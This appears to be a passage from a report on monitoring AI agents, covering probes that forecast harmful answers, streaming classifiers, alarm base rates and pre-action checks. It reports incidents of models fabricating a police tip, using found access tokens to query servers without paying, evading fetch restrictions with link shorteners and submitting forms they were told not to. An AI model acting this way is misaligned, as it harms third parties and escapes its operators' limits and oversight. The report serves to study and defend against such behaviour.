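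Perfect choices are a strong assumption. The real critic also chose between runs on tasks where one run succeeded and the other failed. It picked the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are too small to show whether the critic chooses better than chance, so the case for choosing between finished runs depends on having a good judge. Automatic tests can fill that role for some coding tasks. Two complete runs also take about twice the computation and, like rollouts, are unsuitable for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

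### Outcomes that stopped runs never reveal

Stopping a run also prevents the operator from learning whether it would have succeeded. Suppose a monitor stops 200 of 1,000 runs, and 640 of the other 800 succeed. The false-stop rate is the share of would-be successes that were stopped. It is zero if all 200 stopped runs would have failed, but 100/740, or 13.5%, if 100 of them would have succeeded. The operator's records are the same in both cases, so the rate can't be calculated from them.

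Retraining the monitor on records of the runs it supervised can preserve its mistakes. If it wrongly stops every run that begins with a long search through the files, none of those runs will finish, and the records will contain no examples of that approach working.

Letting a random share of the flagged runs continue solves this problem. If each flagged run continues with probability q, then:

estimated successes among all flagged runs = (successes among those that continued) / q

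Suppose q is 10%, so about 20 of the 200 flagged runs continue, and five of them succeed. Each continued run represents ten flagged runs, so about 50 of the 200 would have succeeded if allowed to continue. Stopping all 200 would give a false-stop rate of 50/690, or about 7%. With only 20 continued runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 13%, but the estimate improves as more runs accumulate. The operator gives up about a tenth of the savings by letting these runs continue.

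The operator must choose at random which flagged runs to continue. If only the runs with the mildest alarms continue, the operator will learn little about the more serious ones. The probability of continuing a run, q, can vary with the monitor's score, as long as it is known and never zero. When retraining the monitor, the operator should count each continued run 1/q times so that flagged runs have their proper weight.

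The same method works for a critic that corrects runs. In their pilot, Vasudev and colleagues estimated r and d by running the same tasks with and without the critic. In ordinary use, an agent usually attempts each task only once, but the operator can withhold the correction at random after some alarms and compare the success rates of corrected and uncorrected runs. This comparison measures the net effect of correction, but not how many runs it rescued or how many it ruined.

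Letting a random sample of flagged runs continue is reasonable when a failed run wastes only computation. But if runs are flagged because the agent may be about to delete a customer's data, the operator can't let one in ten of them continue just to check the forecast.

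## Forecasting harmful endings

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. An automated test required it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

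Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police later found Claude's false tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it.

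A monitor that predicts task failure would probably not have stopped this run, because the model was doing what the task required. A monitor designed to detect bad intentions might have missed it too. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

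In other cases, failure and harm are connected. Anthropic classes most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", where a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, Claude Mythos 5, a much stronger model, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns outside testers that agents facing an unsolvable task often look for other ways to complete it, and may then act outside the permitted scope. A monitor that recognises a stuck agent might therefore give some warning of this kind of harm. The tests of StopLoss and similar monitors don't show how much warning, because they counted only failed tasks.

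### Predicting whether a model will refuse

Written answers are easier to study than actions because researchers can generate thousands of harmful answers without affecting anyone. Many models also write a long chain of reasoning that a monitor can read before the answer begins.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave open reasoning models harmful requests from three benchmarks. They cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence and had the model answer from each cut. An automatic judge labeled the answers safe (a refusal) or unsafe. The researchers then trained a probe, a logistic regression on the model's activations at the last token of a sentence, to predict the judge's label.

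They compared the probe with monitors that read the text of the reasoning. Their F1 score uses the same formula as the one for ProcessBench, but combines precision, the share of answers labelled safe that really are safe, with recall, the share of safe answers that the monitor finds. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for a model with seven billion parameters and 500 tokens of reasoning:

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
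|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the overall rate of safe answers | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Fine-tuned text classifier (ModernBERT) | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| The benchmark's own harm classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

On StrongReject, about 27 of every 100 answers were safe. If the probe's precision and recall for safe answers were both 69%, it would catch about 65 of the 73 harmful answers and wrongly flag about 8 of the 27 safe ones. Those false alarms would do little damage, since the user would have received a refusal anyway. False alarms on ordinary requests would matter much more, but the benchmarks contain only harmful requests.

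Seven computer science graduate students tried the same task on 60 examples. The probe, trained on 100 examples, did better than the students and GPT-4.1. Students who had studied the training examples did worse than those who had not. Judging from interviews, they seemed to have relied on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning. The groups were so small that the difference between them may be due to chance, but the reasoning text can mislead even a careful reader. In one example, the model's reasoning identified the request as illegal, but the model then answered it in detail.

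The probe's F1 rose steadily as it saw more of the reasoning, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable forecast requires about half of the reasoning. The starting score of 50 is already well above guessing, presumably because models refuse some kinds of request more often than others, and only the improvement over that score can come from the reasoning.

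Chan and colleagues also trained separate probes for particular distances, for example to predict the answer 50 sentences ahead. To their surprise, probes trained only on complete reasoning made better early forecasts. They suggest that the model's eventual response may be largely settled early, with later sentences mostly elaborating on it. If so, the early scores are weak partly because of the probe rather than real uncertainty about the ending. Having the model answer several times from each cut would test this, because even the answers from early cuts would agree if the ending were already settled.

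The study used only open models that developers had fine-tuned on mathematics and science without further safety training, which made them much more likely to answer harmful requests. A probe trained on a model that refuses almost all such requests would have far fewer harmful answers to learn from.

### Reasoning that looks safe before a harmful answer

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) measured how often the text of a model's reasoning is misleading. Across seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

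Their probe uses max pooling. At each token, a small network converts the model's activations into a set of features, and the probe records the highest value each feature has reached so far. It then estimates the chance of a harmful answer from these maximum values. A last-token probe uses only the current values, so if a feature responds strongly to a plan in the third sentence, that probe may have lost the signal by the fortieth, while the pooled probe still has it.

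On the WildGuardTest prompts, the average AUC was 0.925 with max pooling and 0.913 with a running average, but only 0.720 with the last token. The last-token estimate also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so whether it raised an alarm would depend heavily on when the operator looked. Three language models that judged the reasoning text scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

The probe did much worse on the cases where the text didn't help predict the ending. When the researchers set the threshold to give 5% false alarms, the probe caught about 40% of the harmful answers that followed safe-looking reasoning and missed the other 60%. Guessing at the same false alarm rate would catch 5%, so the activations contain information that the text lacks.

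One reason may be what the probe learns during training. In the version that took the least labour, the researchers put texts already labelled as harmful or harmless into a template that asked the model whether the text was harmful. For the five Llama and Qwen models, max-pooled probes trained this way came within 0.03 AUC of probes trained on the models' own reasoning and answers. For the two Gemma models, the AUC was lower by 0.10 and 0.12. A probe trained on templates learns to recognise harmful content, but its training data contains no examples of a model deciding whether to help, so it should work best when harmful content already appears in the request or the reasoning.

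Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on how the probe's estimate changes over time, including its average, its trend and where it settles. This did not significantly improve detection after safe-looking reasoning. It helped most on data unlike the probe's training data. In the 34 combinations of model, training data and test data where the probe's AUC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised the AUC by an average of 0.217.

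Part of that gain is less impressive than it looks, because the probe did worse than chance with Gemma-4-12B on the Aegis dataset. Its AUC was 0.307, so it usually ranked harmful cases as safer than harmless ones. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.693. The classifier reached 0.802, or 0.933 after training on Aegis.

### Different signals for harm and for mistakes

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also used the same method to predict wrong answers to mathematics problems. Those forecasts were nearly as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end, whereas forecasts of harm kept improving as the reasoning went on.

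The ten most informative features for predicting harm did not overlap with the ten for predicting mathematical errors. Predictions of harm depended mainly on where the probe's estimate settled, and predictions of errors on how much it fluctuated. The method works for both purposes, but an operator can't assume that a monitor trained to predict errors will also predict harm.

The early signal for mathematics may come partly from recognising hard questions, since the forecasts also use the prompt. It was weaker than the signal for harm. Probes without the second classifier had an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH problems.

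A late forecast of harm can still be in time for a written answer, because the operator can hold the answer back until the reasoning is finished. But many chatbots show each word as soon as the model writes it, so the user may have read most of a harmful answer before a late forecast arrives.

### Stopping an answer as it appears

A streaming classifier reads an answer while the model is writing it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that probability exceeds a threshold. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic built one for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), along with a second classifier that checks the user's request. They trained both on synthetic examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content.

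The classifier forecasts harm in the same way that the value models described earlier forecast reward. Suppose its estimate is 0.02 after a general introduction, 0.3 after a heading that introduces instructions and 0.8 as the first instruction begins. With a threshold of 0.5, the system stops at the start of that instruction, before the user has received anything useful. A classifier that judged only the text so far might not flag the answer until the instruction was complete. Checking every token also gives the system many chances to stop a harmless answer, so the threshold has to allow for repeated checks, as it does for agents.

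Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that lowers both figures by working in two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange, and a larger one examines only those that look suspicious. This system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic also runs real-time classifiers on the inputs and outputs of its released models to block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware.

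### One real alarm in 560

These small percentages matter because harm is usually rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. In 10,000 runs, it will raise an average of 0.9 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 560 is real. In general, if π is the share of harmful runs, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate:

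P(harmful | alarm) = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·a)

The AUC does not reveal this problem, because it compares one harmful run with one harmless run, however rare the harmful ones are. The table keeps the detection rate at 90%:

| Share of harmful runs | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 15% |
| 9 in 43 | 5% | 83% |

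The last row's rate comes from a real test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses 43 runs in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of the runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would be very useful in a test like this.

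Such incidents are much rarer across a company's whole records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

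That is one known incident per 120 million transcripts. The first scan did not look for harm, so its selections were not false alarms in the usual sense. But a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 24 million transcripts, more than twice as many as the first scan selected. All four incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner, so monitoring such tests closely would have been far more productive than monitoring everything equally.

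Acting on an alarm can be worthwhile even if it is probably false. Let p be the chance that a flagged run is harmful, H the cost of the harm and C the cost of stopping a harmless run. Stopping every flagged run pays if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

When only 1 alarm in 560 is real, stopping at each alarm is worthwhile only if the harm is roughly 560 times as bad as a needless stop. An automated web test is easy to repeat, so even a modest harm could justify interrupting it. Stopping a customer's day-long project is much more disruptive, and users would soon abandon a monitor that did so in 5% of cases.

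The detection rate is also hard to measure when harm is rare. By the formula used earlier to certify survival rates, a test needs at least 29 harmful runs to show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects more than 90% of them, even if the monitor catches every one in the test. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, an operator would need about 290,000 ordinary runs to collect that many. Researchers therefore use prompts and tests in which harm is common. The detection rate they measure may not hold in ordinary use, just as StopLoss's false-stop rate changed when its designers moved to harder tasks.

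### Checking an action before it runs

An agent first proposes an action, such as submitting a form, and then the computer carries it out. A monitor placed between these two steps can prevent the damage. It has to estimate:

expected damage = damage from the action itself + average later damage if the action goes ahead

For an irreversible act, such as sending the police tip, the first term accounts for most of the damage, and the monitor can read the proposed action in full. A model comparing the tip with the web page could have detected, without predicting anything ten steps ahead, that the tip referred to a description that was not on the page.

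The second term is harder to estimate. Bot Mutiny describes another case, involving an online property map run by a local government. Claude Mythos 5 opened the map's settings file, which contained valid access tokens, and then used those tokens to query the map's server directly. Reading the file caused no damage by itself. To stop the model at that point, a monitor would have had to predict both what the file contained and what the model would do with it. Checking each later request would have been easier if the monitor had information about where the tokens came from.

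In August 2026, Anthropic described a classifier that checks actions in its cyber tests for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape the test environment or probe it aggressively. If it finds any of these, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a modified version during training, to avoid teaching models to evade the monitor. By October, the company had also built tooling that, in tests, blocked every case in its report. That check was necessary, but it used cases the builders already knew, and it doesn't show how well the tooling would handle new ones or how often it would block harmless actions.

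The alternative is to prohibit dangerous actions by rule. If the software cannot submit forms, the agent cannot send a false tip, regardless of the forecast. The rule also requires no training examples of harm. But it blocks harmless forms too, including many searches and bookings, so it suits a test on random web pages better than an agent that arranges travel.

The rule has to be built into the software, because a model may not follow an instruction. Fortune reports another case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Technical limits can also have gaps. Anthropic found models using link-shortening services to get around restrictions on its tool for fetching web pages. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic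 concluded from the first three that it had relied too heavily on a single layer of defence.

A monitor can back up a rule in case it fails, while the rule can protect the operator until the monitor is proven. By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

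Rules can also reduce false alarms. Suppose that only 200 of the 10,000 runs in the earlier example try to submit a form, and that the one harmful run is among them. If a rule sends only those 200 runs to the monitor, the monitor will raise about 10 false alarms instead of 500, and about 1 alarm in 12 will be real. False alarms fall because the monitor examines far fewer harmless runs, even though its accuracy is unchanged.

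With so few alarms, the operator can pause each flagged run and ask a person to decide, so a false alarm only delays a run briefly instead of ending it. This works only if the person takes each alarm seriously, which is difficult when 11 out of 12 are false. Anthropic had a similar problem when automated monitors flagged faulty training environments. Human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.
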